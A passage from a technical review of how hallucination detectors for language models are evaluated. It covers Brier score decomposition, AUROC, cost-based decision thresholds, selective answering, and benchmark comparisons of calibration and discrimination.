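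where $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. All three are zero only for a perfect forecast. Short of perfection, a smaller value of one term isn't always an improvement. Recalibrating the 100-answer example raises the variance mismatch, $(\sigma_s-\sigma_y)^2$, from 0.021 to 0.070, because an honest detector with limited information has to give less extreme scores than the outcomes themselves. For deciding whether a detector needs recalibration or better evidence, Murphy's split is more useful.

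### AUROC and the discrimination component

Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the scores changes neither AUROC nor the discrimination component. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared the two across the many entries in a forecasting contest and found a strong association. AUROC was only weakly associated with the Brier score itself. AUROC and the discrimination component can still disagree, for two reasons.

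The main difference between AUROC and the discrimination component is that only the discrimination component depends on the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong. AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones in pairs, so how common errors are doesn't affect it. Suppose the detector in the 100-answer example is used on a better model that gets only 3% of its answers wrong, and that wrong and right answers each keep the same spread of scores. AUROC is still 0.743, but the discrimination component falls from 0.0372 to about 0.0009. Even among the answers with the highest score, fewer than 10% are now wrong, so the best recalibrated forecast is hardly better than forecasting 3% for every answer.

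AUROC is therefore better for checking whether a detector ranks equally well on test sets with different error rates, while the discrimination component better measures how much the detector improves probability forecasts on a particular set. The detector's usefulness for a given decision also depends on how much harm false alarms and missed errors would cause.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, for example, a Qwen probe had a higher AUROC on the question set RepLiQA than on SQuAD 2.0 (0.996 against 0.947) but a lower discrimination component (0.147 against 0.167). The discrimination component cannot exceed the uncertainty component, which was only 0.162 on RepLiQA, where 80% of the questions were answerable, compared with 0.25 on SQuAD 2.0. The probe achieved about 91% of the possible discrimination on RepLiQA and 67% on SQuAD 2.0. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare components only within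 a dataset.

The other reason is that risk may not rise steadily with the score. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 25 have a score of 0.1, 50 have 0.5 and 25 have 0.9. Fifteen answers are wrong in each of the outer groups, and none are wrong in the middle group. AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as for random scores. Murphy's formula gives a discrimination component of 0.09, because the risk differs greatly between scores. CORP gives only 0.03, because its fitted curve cannot fall as the score rises, so it merges the 0.1 and 0.5 groups.

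A consistency detector could produce this pattern if a model repeated some of its errors in every sample, because those errors would get the lowest scores. AUROC and CORP would both penalize the detector for this, which is reasonable if people will use the score as a ranking. Murphy's version shows that the score still contains information, but using it would mean treating some of the lowest-scoring answers as risky.

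## Decision analysis: what calibration and discrimination are each worth

A hallucination detector is useful if it helps someone decide which answers to check. The components of the Brier score don't directly show how much it helps, because they are measured in squared probability rather than time or money. Decision analysis estimates the benefit in those units by assigning a loss to each check and each missed error.

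### The cost–loss rule

Suppose that a check costs $C$ and always reveals whether an answer is wrong, and that using a wrong answer unchecked loses $L$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being wrong, skipping the check loses $pL$ on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

$$p > \theta, \qquad \text{where } \theta = C/L.$$

If looking up a citation takes 5 minutes and fixing a false one takes 100, every citation with more than a 5% chance of being false is worth looking up. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) describes a detector that flags anything above 0.5 by default but lets users move the threshold to suit how much trouble checks and missed errors cause them. The default suits only people for whom a check is half as much trouble as a missed error.

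The detector in the 100-answer example gave scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to groups in which 60%, 40% and 12% of the answers were wrong. If a missed error costs 1 and a check costs 0.45, the possible policies cost the following amounts:

| Policy | Answers checked | Cost of checks | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Check everything | 100 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
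| Check raw scores above 0.45 | 50 | 22.5 | 6 | 28.5 |
| Check recalibrated scores above 0.45 | 20 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Perfect knowledge | 30 | 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 |

Recalibration lowers the middle group's score from 0.5 to 0.4, so the user stops checking those 30 answers. The checks added 13.5 to the total loss and caught 12 errors, each with a loss of 1, so dropping them reduces the loss by 1.5. A much larger gap of 13.5 remains between the recalibrated scores and perfect knowledge of which answers are wrong, and only better discrimination can close it.

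The simple rule assumes that checks catch every error. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) analyses checks that catch only a fraction $\rho$ of errors. For a single answer, its rule amounts to checking when $p > C/(\rho L)$. If checks catch 80% of errors, the threshold in the example rises from 0.45 to about 0.56. The 20 riskiest answers are still worth checking, but the total cost is 29.4, only slightly lower than the cost of checking nothing.

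Some users can also discard an answer without checking it thoroughly. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that the best policy for these users has two thresholds. The user accepts answers that look safe on a quick check, rejects those that look bad, and runs a thorough check only on those in between. Calibration matters more here because the scores need to be right near both thresholds.

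### Elementary scores and the Murphy curve

Different users have different values of $\theta$. The elementary score measures how well a detector serves a user with one particular value:

$$S_\theta(s,y) = \begin{cases} 2\theta & \text{if } s > \theta \text{ and the answer is right } (y=0),\\ 2(1-\theta) & \text{if } s < \theta \text{ and the answer is wrong } (y=1),\\ 0 & \text{if the decision is correct.}\end{cases}$$

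(If the score exactly equals $\theta$, the penalty is $2\theta(1-\theta)$.)

The penalties follow from the cost–loss rule with $L=1$. A needless check wastes $\theta$. A missed error loses 1, but checking that answer would have cost $\theta$ even with perfect knowledge, so the avoidable loss is $1-\theta$. The elementary score is therefore twice the extra cost compared with perfect knowledge. In the example, using the raw scores costs 15 more than perfect knowledge over 100 answers, so the average elementary score is 0.30. Recalibration lowers it to 0.27.

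A Murphy curve plots the average elementary score against $\theta$, and the area under it is the Brier score. For a single answer that is right, the penalty is $2\theta$ for every $\theta$ below the score $s$, so the area is $s^2$. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is $2(1-\theta)$ for every $\theta$ above $s$, so the area is $(1-s)^2$. These areas are the squared differences that the Brier score averages.

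The Brier score is thus an average over users whose cost ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any one user has a single ratio, often a small one. If a check takes a minute and a missed error wastes an hour, $\theta$ is about 0.017, and most of the area under the curve comes from users with much higher ratios.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use the solar flare forecasts from the previous section to show how much this can matter. The Korean forecast had a better Brier score than the Dublin one, but their Murphy curves cross. The Dublin forecast is better for thresholds up to about 0.30, and the Korean forecast is better above 0.50. Someone who can cheaply protect equipment against flares should therefore prefer the Dublin forecast, even without recalibrating it. The US forecast has a lower curve than the Korean one at every threshold, so it is the better of those two for every user.

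The split into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty also works for a single threshold. At $\theta = 0.45$, these components are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.33 in the 100-answer example. In cost terms, miscalibration adds 1.5, and discrimination saves 3 compared with checking nothing.

### Where calibration pays

The value of calibration depends on the loss assigned to each check. The table below again uses the 100-answer example, with a loss of 1 for each missed error. "No detector" means checking every answer or none, whichever gives the lower total loss.

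| Cost of a check | No detector | Raw scores | Recalibrated scores | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.45 | 30 | 28.5 | 27 | 13.5 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 34 | 30 | 24 |

When a check costs 0.30, recalibration saves nothing, because the raw and recalibrated scores put the same answers above the threshold. Discrimination saves 9, its maximum in this example, because 0.30 is also the base rate, so without a detector, checking everything costs the same as checking nothing. When a check costs 0.80, the raw scores are worse than having no detector, because the user believes the score of 0.9 and spends 16 to catch 12 errors.

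*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this waste. If answers with a given score have a true error rate of $c$, miscalibration wastes $L\,|c-\theta|$ per answer when the raw and recalibrated scores lead to different decisions, and nothing otherwise. For the middle group at $\theta = 0.45$, that is $30 \times |0.40 - 0.45| = 1.5$, as in the first table.

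A large miscalibration can therefore be harmless while a small one leads to worse decisions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this on hate-speech detection, with 6 pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds. Their estimate of how much miscalibration harmed decisions closely tracked how much recalibration improved them ($r^2 = 0.88$). ECE and three other measures of calibration error predicted that improvement very poorly.

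They also point out that a user can move the threshold instead of recalibrating the scores. In the example, checking answers with raw scores above 0.6 instead of 0.45 gives the same cost as recalibration, 27. This works whenever risk never falls as the score rises. The user still needs labelled answers to find the right threshold, as they would for calibration.

Grouping loss also adds to the user's costs. In the earlier case, 10 of the 20 answers scored 0.9 were about people (all wrong) and 10 were about places (2 wrong). If a check costs 0.45 and a missed error costs 1, a detector that separated the two kinds would let the user skip checking the answers about places. This would save 4.5 in checks and miss 2 more errors, for a net saving of 2.5, which is more than recalibration saved.

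Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this saving, because the grouping loss alone isn't enough to calculate it exactly. For these 20 answers the bounds are about 2.0 and 2.8. Grouping loss tends to harm decisions most when the group's average risk is close to the threshold, because some answers' own risks are then likely to be on the other side of it.

Calibration near the threshold can also be hard to achieve. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make automated decisions, compares a threshold set only from the losses assigned to wrong actions and reviews with one fitted to labelled data. When a wrong action counted as ten reviews, the two did about equally well for one model, with average losses equivalent to 0.248 and 0.234 reviews per item. When a wrong action counted as 100 reviews, the fitted threshold did worse on new data for another model,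 with an average loss of 0.90 against 0.59, because it depended on a handful of errors.

Recalibration sometimes increased the cost at the same 100-to-1 ratio. In one test, adjusting all the scores with a single parameter raised the cost per item from 0.83 to 1.01, slightly more than the cost of reviewing everything. The adjustment was too crude to fix the extreme scores, which were the only ones that mattered at this ratio.

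### Users who check a fixed number

A reviewer who has time to check 20 answers will take the 20 with the highest scores. In the 100-answer example, these are the same 20 answers whether the scores are raw or recalibrated, so the reviewer catches the same 12 errors. Calibration is worth nothing to this reviewer, although it would help a manager decide whether 20 is the right number to check.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, show that the way people choose a threshold determines which measure they should care about. If each user sets the threshold equal to $\theta$, the average loss over evenly spread values of $\theta$ is the Brier score. If each user instead flags a share $1-\theta$ of the cases, whatever their scores, the average loss is

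$$\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})(1 - 2\,\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{3},$$

which depends on the detector only through AUROC. They illustrate this with two classifiers:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Average loss, threshold set to $\theta$ | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Average loss, share flagged set to $1-\theta$ | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Classifier A is the better choice if only its ranking is used, even though it is the worse choice if its scores are taken literally. Flagging a share of $1-\theta$ isn't always sensible, though. In the 100-answer example, when each check costs 0.45, it means checking 55 answers at a total cost of about 30.2, slightly more than the cost of checking none.

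### Should discrimination come first?

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for prioritizing discrimination over calibration. If a model can only answer a question or decline, it has to decline whenever it is unsure to avoid errors, which also withholds correct answers. They call this loss a "utility tax", and calibration alone doesn't reduce it.

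One paper simulates a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut errors to 5%, the model has to discard 52% of its correct answers if its confidence has an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% if the AUROC is 0.85. It discards less than 5% of its correct answers only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. In the studies the paper reviews, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

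Yona and colleagues simulate 25,000 answers. They draw the confidence of correct answers from one Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) and the confidence of wrong answers from another that overlaps it. They then recalibrate with isotonic regression, so that calibration is nearly perfect and the overlap alone causes the tax.

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and ends with about 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 declined. About 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong. With the same two distributions, reducing that share to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the correct answers, compared with about half under the paper's definition.

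However, the tax depends on the shape of the distributions as well as on AUROC. The detector in the 100-answer example has an AUROC of 0.743. Withholding the answers in its two riskiest groups cuts errors by the same four-fifths, from 30 to 6, but discards only 37% of the correct answers. Yona and colleagues advise against relying on AUROC or ECE, and recommend plotting how many correct answers are kept at each error rate.

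A more serious objection, which Yona and colleagues also make, is that a model can answer and say how sure it is instead of declining. If a model is 60% sure of each answer in a group and 60% of them are right, declining them all loses the correct ones, whereas answering with "I'm about 60% sure" keeps them. But the stated confidence has to be calibrated to help a reader decide which answers to check.

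Yona and colleagues set a slightly different standard, that a model's stated confidence should match how consistently it would give the same answer. They call the confident errors that remain once it does "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. For someone relying on the answer, an honest mistake does as much harm as any other missed error.

Cost-based thresholds also need calibrated numbers, as the example with checks at 0.80 showed. This supports Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's preference for calibrated scores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* that ranking accuracy doesn't determine the error rate among the answers a system gives. Their method uses a small labelled set to measure how often each check, such as solving a problem again, agrees with right answers and with wrong ones. It answered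 76.1% of mathematics problems on average, and fewer than 1.5% of its answers were wrong in each of the 15 test splits.

That result supports the case for both calibration and discrimination. The labelled set lets Lee and colleagues predict how many answers they can give, and solving a problem again adds evidence, which improves discrimination.

Yona and colleagues have the stronger case when labelled data are available, because recalibration is then easy and poor discrimination is the main obstacle. Choosing a detector by calibration alone can also lead to a poor choice. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, the best-calibrated one had an AUROC of only 0.527. But without labelled data from the setting where people will use the detector, calibration may be the more urgent problem, since misleading scores can do more harm than having no detector.

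### The selective classification gap

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) breaks down the accuracy that a system loses by choosing imperfectly which questions to answer. Let coverage, $c$, be the share of questions it answers, and let $a$ be its accuracy if it answers everything. With a perfect ranking of the questions, its accuracy would be 100% up to a coverage of $a$ and $a/c$ beyond that. The selective classification gap, $\Delta(c)$, is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy.

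In the 100-answer example, $a$ is 0.70. If the system gives only the 50 answers with the lowest scores, 44 are right, so its accuracy is 88% and the gap is 0.12. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by five terms:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

- Bayes noise ($\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$) is the error that even the best possible model would make on the questions answered, because the input doesn't settle the answer.
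- Approximation error ($\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$) comes from a model that is too limited to match the best possible one.
- Ranking error ($\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$) is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong questions. It equals the average chance of being right on the best selection of that size, minus the average chance on the selection actually made.
- Statistical noise ($\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$) comes from measuring accuracy on a limited sample of $n$ answers, and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.
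- Residual slack ($\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$) covers imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data in use.

For a fixed language model, a better detector mainly reduces the ranking error. In the example of answers about people and places, if the system gives 60 answers, the detector selects the 50 with a score of 0.1 and 10 of those with a score of 0.5. About 50 of these 60 answers are right. Replacing the 10 with answers about places, which are 80% right, would raise the total to 52. The ranking error is $2/60$, or 0.033, out of a gap of 0.167.

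Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores selects the same answers, so it leaves the gap unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on image classification with three neural networks. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence with a single parameter, consistently improved ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changed the order of the scores. In other tests, the gap grew as the images became less like the training data.

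The five terms are more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how much each contributes to the gap. Their sum is only an upper bound on the gap, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact. Their formula for approximation error is also questionable, because it gives the maximum penalty to a confident and correct "no" on a yes-or-no question. Most of the experiments use images. The theory also treats all errors as equally serious, so it doesn't show what calibration is worth to someone for whom some errors are worse than others.

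### When people learn from the scores

So far, we have assumed that the user applies a threshold mechanically. People may also change their own judgement after seeing a model's probabilities, and well-calibrated probabilities aren't necessarily the best ones to learn from.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 images, learning the right answer after each, and then another 100, seeing an AI model's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 images without feedback or AI, for a bonus that depended on their Brier score.

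All participants saw predictions from the same model, which was about 94% accurate, but each of the three groups of 100 people saw them in a different form. The first group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy (miscalibration of 0.036). The second saw recalibrated probabilities (miscalibration of 0.005), more than 80% of which were below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only the predicted label, "blast" or "non-blast".

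The group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, while the other two groups hardly changed. Its miscalibration component fell by 0.020, from 0.063 to about 0.041 (95% interval for the change 0.011 to 0.030). This improvement was 0.026 larger than in the recalibrated group (interval 0.013 to 0.039) and 0.021 larger than in the group that saw only labels (0.008 to 0.034).

Discrimination improved by 0.010 in the cautious group, but not reliably more than in the other groups. Accuracy started at around 70% and rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups. The participants seem to have learned to be less certain in general, not to recognize which cells were difficult. That was still valuable, because the cautious group's Brier score, calculated by adding up its components, improved from about 0.255, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, to about 0.22.

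The likely explanation is that novices were overconfident, and a cautious model gave them a better example to copy than one that was nearly always certain. The same display might not help experts or people who are already too cautious. The experiment covered one task in one session. Participants took the final test without the AI, so the experiment didn't measure how well people decide when they can see a score. The paper cites earlier work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which more extreme AI advice made assisted decisions more accurate. The paper recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and clearly disclosing any version that has a different purpose, such as teaching.

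## Benchmark comparisons of calibration and discrimination

Some studies measure calibration and discrimination separately on the same data, usually with ECE and AUROC. Others split a single score into calibration and discrimination components, which also shows how much each contributes to the difference between two methods.

### Calibration error beside AUROC

*HalluScan* reports ECE and AUROC for six detectors on 600 answers. Four small open models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) each answered 50 questions from each of three sets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science). A program labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers.

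| Detector | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (flipped) | 0.083 | 0.527 |
| Entailment check | 0.368 | 0.584 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.372 | 0.638 |
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.390 | 0.688 |
| Judge model (flipped) | 0.392 | 0.510 |
| Retrieval plus entailment (flipped) | 0.510 | 0.454 |

Semantic entropy has by far the best ECE but only the fourth-best AUROC. In the first four rows, AUROC improves as ECE gets worse.

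Semantic entropy is the best-calibrated detector in the benchmark, but it may not be able to tell wrong answers from right ones. Its figures are close to those of a constant forecast at the base rate. The test set had 339 wrong answers and 261 right ones, and with those numbers random scores would give an AUROC at least 0.027 away from 0.5 about a quarter of the time.

Three detectors tended to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones, so *HalluScan* replaced each of their scores $s$ with $1-s$ after comparing them with the labels. It incorrectly describes this change as having no effect on calibration. The retrieval detector gave almost every answer a score of about 0.94, roughly 0.38 above the base rate of 0.565. Flipping moved the scores to about 0.06, roughly 0.51 below the base rate, which matches the reported ECE. It also lowered this detector's AUROC over all 600 answers from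 0.546 to 0.454.

Reporting ECE beside AUROC is not a decomposition, because the two don't add up to any score. ECE is an average gap between probabilities, while AUROC is a share of pairs. Two detectors can match on both and still have different Brier scores, as in this example with 100 answers:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for 80 answers, 16 of them wrong | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Score for 20 answers, 10 of them wrong | 0.6 | 1.0 |
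| ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Miscalibration component | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Discrimination component | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Brier score | 0.188 | 0.228 |

A constant forecast of 0.26 would have a Brier score of 0.192, so detector A is slightly better than no detector and detector B is clearly worse. ECE is the same for a gap of 0.1 on every answer as for a gap of 0.5 on a fifth of them and none on the rest. The Brier score squares the gaps, so the second pattern adds five times as much to the score.

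Some large comparisons don't measure calibration. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, more methods than any of the other four comparisons discussed here. It is also the only one of the five to report AUROC alone.

### Decision models as judges

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 9,852 items from six datasets. A decision model chooses a verdict from a fixed list and returns a probability for each option, without writing text. The study compared five decision models (jev, d1, clef, pplx and gpt-6-luna) with gpt-6-sol, a general language model that stated its own probabilities.

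Each item is a question about whether a response contains one particular type of error. Most datasets contain ordinary model output with human annotations, but two contain errors that researchers inserted. The table shows averages over the five decision models.

| Type of error | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Ranking of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.70 |
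| Invents facts | 0.08 | 0.134 | 0.75 |
| Conflicts with the supplied source | 0.07 | 0.093 | 0.74 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.13 | 0.136 | 0.70 |
| Breaks an instruction | 0.14 | 0.145 | 0.64 |

The judges did worst on broken instructions by every measure, but across the other error types, better ranking did not always come with better calibration. Their ranking was best of all five types for invented facts, yet their expected calibration error (ECE) was almost as high there as for self-contradictions. Their ECE was much lower for contradictions of known facts, but their ranking was no better than for self-contradictions.

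These figures describe confidence in the verdict, which is the larger of the two probabilities. The last column gives the chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than an incorrect one, so it isn't comparable with the AUROC of a detector score. ECE for confidence can be low even when the underlying score is miscalibrated.

Suppose a judge scores some responses 0.8 and the rest 0.2, and the error appears in 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. Every score is then 0.1 too low. The judge's confidence is 0.8 in both groups, and its verdicts are right 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. If the groups are equally large, its average accuracy is 80%, which equals its confidence, so ECE for confidence is zero.

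Liu and colleagues therefore also report the direction of the errors, which differs sharply between judges with similar accuracy. In detecting conflicts with a supplied source, the first three judges below had almost the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad responses caught and the share of sound responses passed.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Bad responses missed | Sound responses flagged |
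|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| clef | 68.2% | 60% | 3% |
| gpt-6-luna | 64.0% | 2% | 70% |

At the dataset's error rate of 35%, using gpt-6-sol costs less than using pplx when a check costs less than about 35% as much as a missed error. Whether a detector flags too few or too many responses also depends on the type of error. For example, jev missed 49% and 81% of self-contradictions in two datasets, but flagged 56% of the responses that followed their instructions.

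A judge can have sensible confidence and still be bad at finding errors. The model clef missed 60% of the conflicts with a source, although it gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to only 25% of its verdicts and only 10% of its mistakes. The corresponding figures for gpt-6-sol were 88% and 69%.

The dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence among the decision models, and the model accounted for 15%. Good calibration on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the same judge will be well calibrated on another. The results don't split the Brier score into calibration and discrimination for each type, so they can't show which of the two explains the differences between judges.

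### Answerability probes: discrimination explains the gap

Zhang and colleagues do use a true split. The earlier example from their answerability probes covered one model on one dataset, but the full comparison covers two of each, and the same component dominates throughout.

For each model, they again compared two probes, one trained on unanswerable questions with their passages and one trained with those passages deleted. Both probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model generated any text. The examples used to calibrate both probes included their passages.

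The probes were tested on new material from two datasets. SQuAD 2.0 supplied 1,312 questions, half of them answerable, from 164 articles. RepLiQA supplied 1,280 questions, 80% of them answerable, about 256 fictional documents. The probes' Brier scores were then split into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty using the CORP decomposition.

| Dataset and model | Brier score, passages kept | Brier score, passages deleted | Gap from miscalibration | Gap from discrimination |
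|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Gemma-2-9B | 0.099 | 0.121 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| RepLiQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma-2-9B | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.004 | 0.017 |

(The last two columns don't always add up to the gap because of rounding.)

Discrimination accounts for between three-quarters and nine-tenths of each gap. This is partly a result of the design, because calibrating both probes on the same examples leaves little miscalibration to contribute to the gaps. But the experiment shows that recalibrating on realistic examples couldn't fix a probe trained on unrealistic ones.

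CORP's tendency to overstate both components matters less when comparing two probes on the same questions. AUROC, which doesn't involve a fitted curve, was also higher for the probes trained with passages in all four comparisons, and the confidence intervals for the differences excluded zero.

The advantage doesn't hold in every case. When Zhang and colleagues replaced logistic regression with a simpler probe based on the difference between average hidden states, deleting the passages gave a slightly better Brier score for Gemma on SQuAD 2.0. In that comparison, they combined each probe with a signal from the model's output probabilities.

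In a smaller test by the same group, low accuracy came mostly from the threshold. A probe had to detect whether useful evidence or an irrelevant sentence had been added to a background text. Within each of 24 new scenarios, it ranked the two kinds of text almost perfectly. But with the threshold from training, balanced accuracy was only 64% for Qwen and 59% for Gemma. Choosing a new threshold on other scenarios raised it to 90% and 92%.

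### Self-ratings: miscalibration explains most of the gap

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate their own work on 38 tasks from eight domains. After answering, each model rated seven things from 1 to 10: its effort, understanding, ability and confidence, how pleasant the task was, and how the task affected its self-esteem and its goals.

The tasks were divided into a standard set and a hard set, each with about 400 questions per domain. Most labels came from matching answers to a reference or running code, but a judge model, GPT-OSS 120B, labelled some of the open answers. The researchers rescaled each model's ratings to run from 0 to 1, reversed the effort ratings so that high effort meant a low chance of success, and applied Murphy's decomposition with bins.

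Averaging their results over the 12 models gives these components:

| Rating | Miscalibration, standard | Discrimination, standard | Miscalibration, hard | Discrimination, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Ability | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Confidence | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.202 | 0.020 |

Effort scores better than confidence on both miscalibration and discrimination. On the hard tasks, its advantage is 0.160 in miscalibration and 0.026 in discrimination, so miscalibration accounts for about 86% of the total advantage. On the standard tasks, miscalibration accounts for about 78%. Ideal recalibration would remove the miscalibration part and leave effort with a much smaller lead.

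The calibration advantage also deserves less weight than its size suggests. An effort rating isn't a probability, so its calibration depends on how the researchers rescale it. Confidence ratings were usually too high, especially on the hard tasks, where a rating that stays near the middle of the scale can look better calibrated. Pleasantness, for example, had about half the miscalibration of confidence on those tasks (0.107) but even less discrimination (0.013).

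Rescaling can also make ratings badly miscalibrated. On the standard tasks, the self-esteem ratings from Gemini 3.0 Flash had a miscalibration component of 0.709 and no measurable discrimination. This miscalibration corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.84 between ratings and accuracy, so the rescaled ratings must have been close to 0 on tasks that the model mostly got right. A few unusually high ratings could cause this by stretching the scale.

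Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results on the standard tasks show why miscalibration and discrimination should be considered separately. Its effort ratings had miscalibration of 0.041 and discrimination of 0.032, compared with 0.007 and 0.026 for its confidence ratings. The confidence ratings therefore have the better Brier score by 0.028, but after ideal recalibration the effort ratings would be better by 0.006.

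Bhattacharyya and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues disagree about which component matters most, largely because only Zhang and colleagues recalibrated first. Effort would still have a meaningful, if smaller, advantage over confidence after recalibration. Its discrimination component was more than twice that of confidence on both sets of tasks, and AUROC, which doesn't depend on the rescaling, was also usually higher for effort or ability than for confidence.

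### Three checks on high AUROCs

A high AUROC can come from a flaw in the test set. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of their six datasets put both a correct and a false answer into the model's prompt. A detector can then score well by picking up differences in wording. They applied three checks to eight results with an AUROC above 0.85 for the model Llama-3.3-70B:

- They drew 1,000 new samples from the test set with replacement and calculated AUROC for each. The lower end of the resulting 95% interval had to be above 0.80.
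- They shuffled the test labels 30 times and confirmed that the average AUROC fell to about 0.5.
- They compared the result with a baseline that measures only word overlap between the false answer and the reference answer. The detector had to beat its AUROC by more than 0.05.

Only three of the eight results passed, all on the dataset HaluBench. One came from DRIFT, a probe that the researchers introduced, with an AUROC of 0.915. The other two, with AUROCs of 0.966 and 0.956, both used a method that the paper describes as needing answers in the prompt, so only DRIFT clearly passed. The older probe SAPLMA scored almost as high as DRIFT on HaluBench (0.911), but it is not among the checked results.

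The results that failed include some perfect scores. One method had an AUROC of 1.00 on the HaluEval dataset, where the word-overlap baseline reached 0.98. The most convincing evidence comes from rerunning DRIFT on HaluEval with answers that the model wrote itself. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, which a loss of calibration can't explain.

The second of the three checks is less informative than the others because it can fail only by chance. Randomly shuffled labels give any fixed set of detector scores an average AUROC of 0.5. A stronger version would shuffle the training labels and retrain the probe. The spread of the shuffled results would also be useful, because it shows how high an AUROC can get by chance.

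The word-overlap check is more demanding, but it detects only one kind of shortcut and can miss others, such as sentence structure. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench, about two-thirds of the way from chance to DRIFT's result, so much of the discrimination on HaluBench could still come from the text.

DRIFT's success didn't extend to RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied documents and human experts annotated. DRIFT and SAPLMA had AUROCs of 0.47 and 0.46 there, and a DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench reached only 0.52. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table gives 0.78 for a method based on how much hidden states vary between samples. That result should be retested before anyone concludes that hidden states are useless on this dataset.

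### Artificial errors and text length

Artificial test cases can also make detection look easier than it is. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on examples with deleted passages. The probes had AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 when the unanswerable test questions also had their passages deleted, but 0.534 to 0.924, depending on the model and layer, when those questions kept their passages.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. When detecting invented facts, pplx had a balanced accuracy of 95% on a dataset whose errors GPT-4o had inserted, but 64% on ordinary model responses that humans had annotated. It also caught 91% of the self-contradictions that researchers had added to documents as new sentences, but only 32% of those that replaced an existing sentence.

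Length is another possible shortcut. On RepLiQA, a classifier that used only the number of words in the question and passage had a balanced accuracy of 95%, higher than the probes for Qwen (92%) and Gemma (87%). Its Brier score of 0.041 was slightly better than the Gemma probe's. On SQuAD 2.0, simple text classifiers did little better than chance, with balanced accuracies of 51% to 54%. The probes' discrimination on SQuAD 2.0 is therefore stronger evidence that hidden states contain information beyond surface features.

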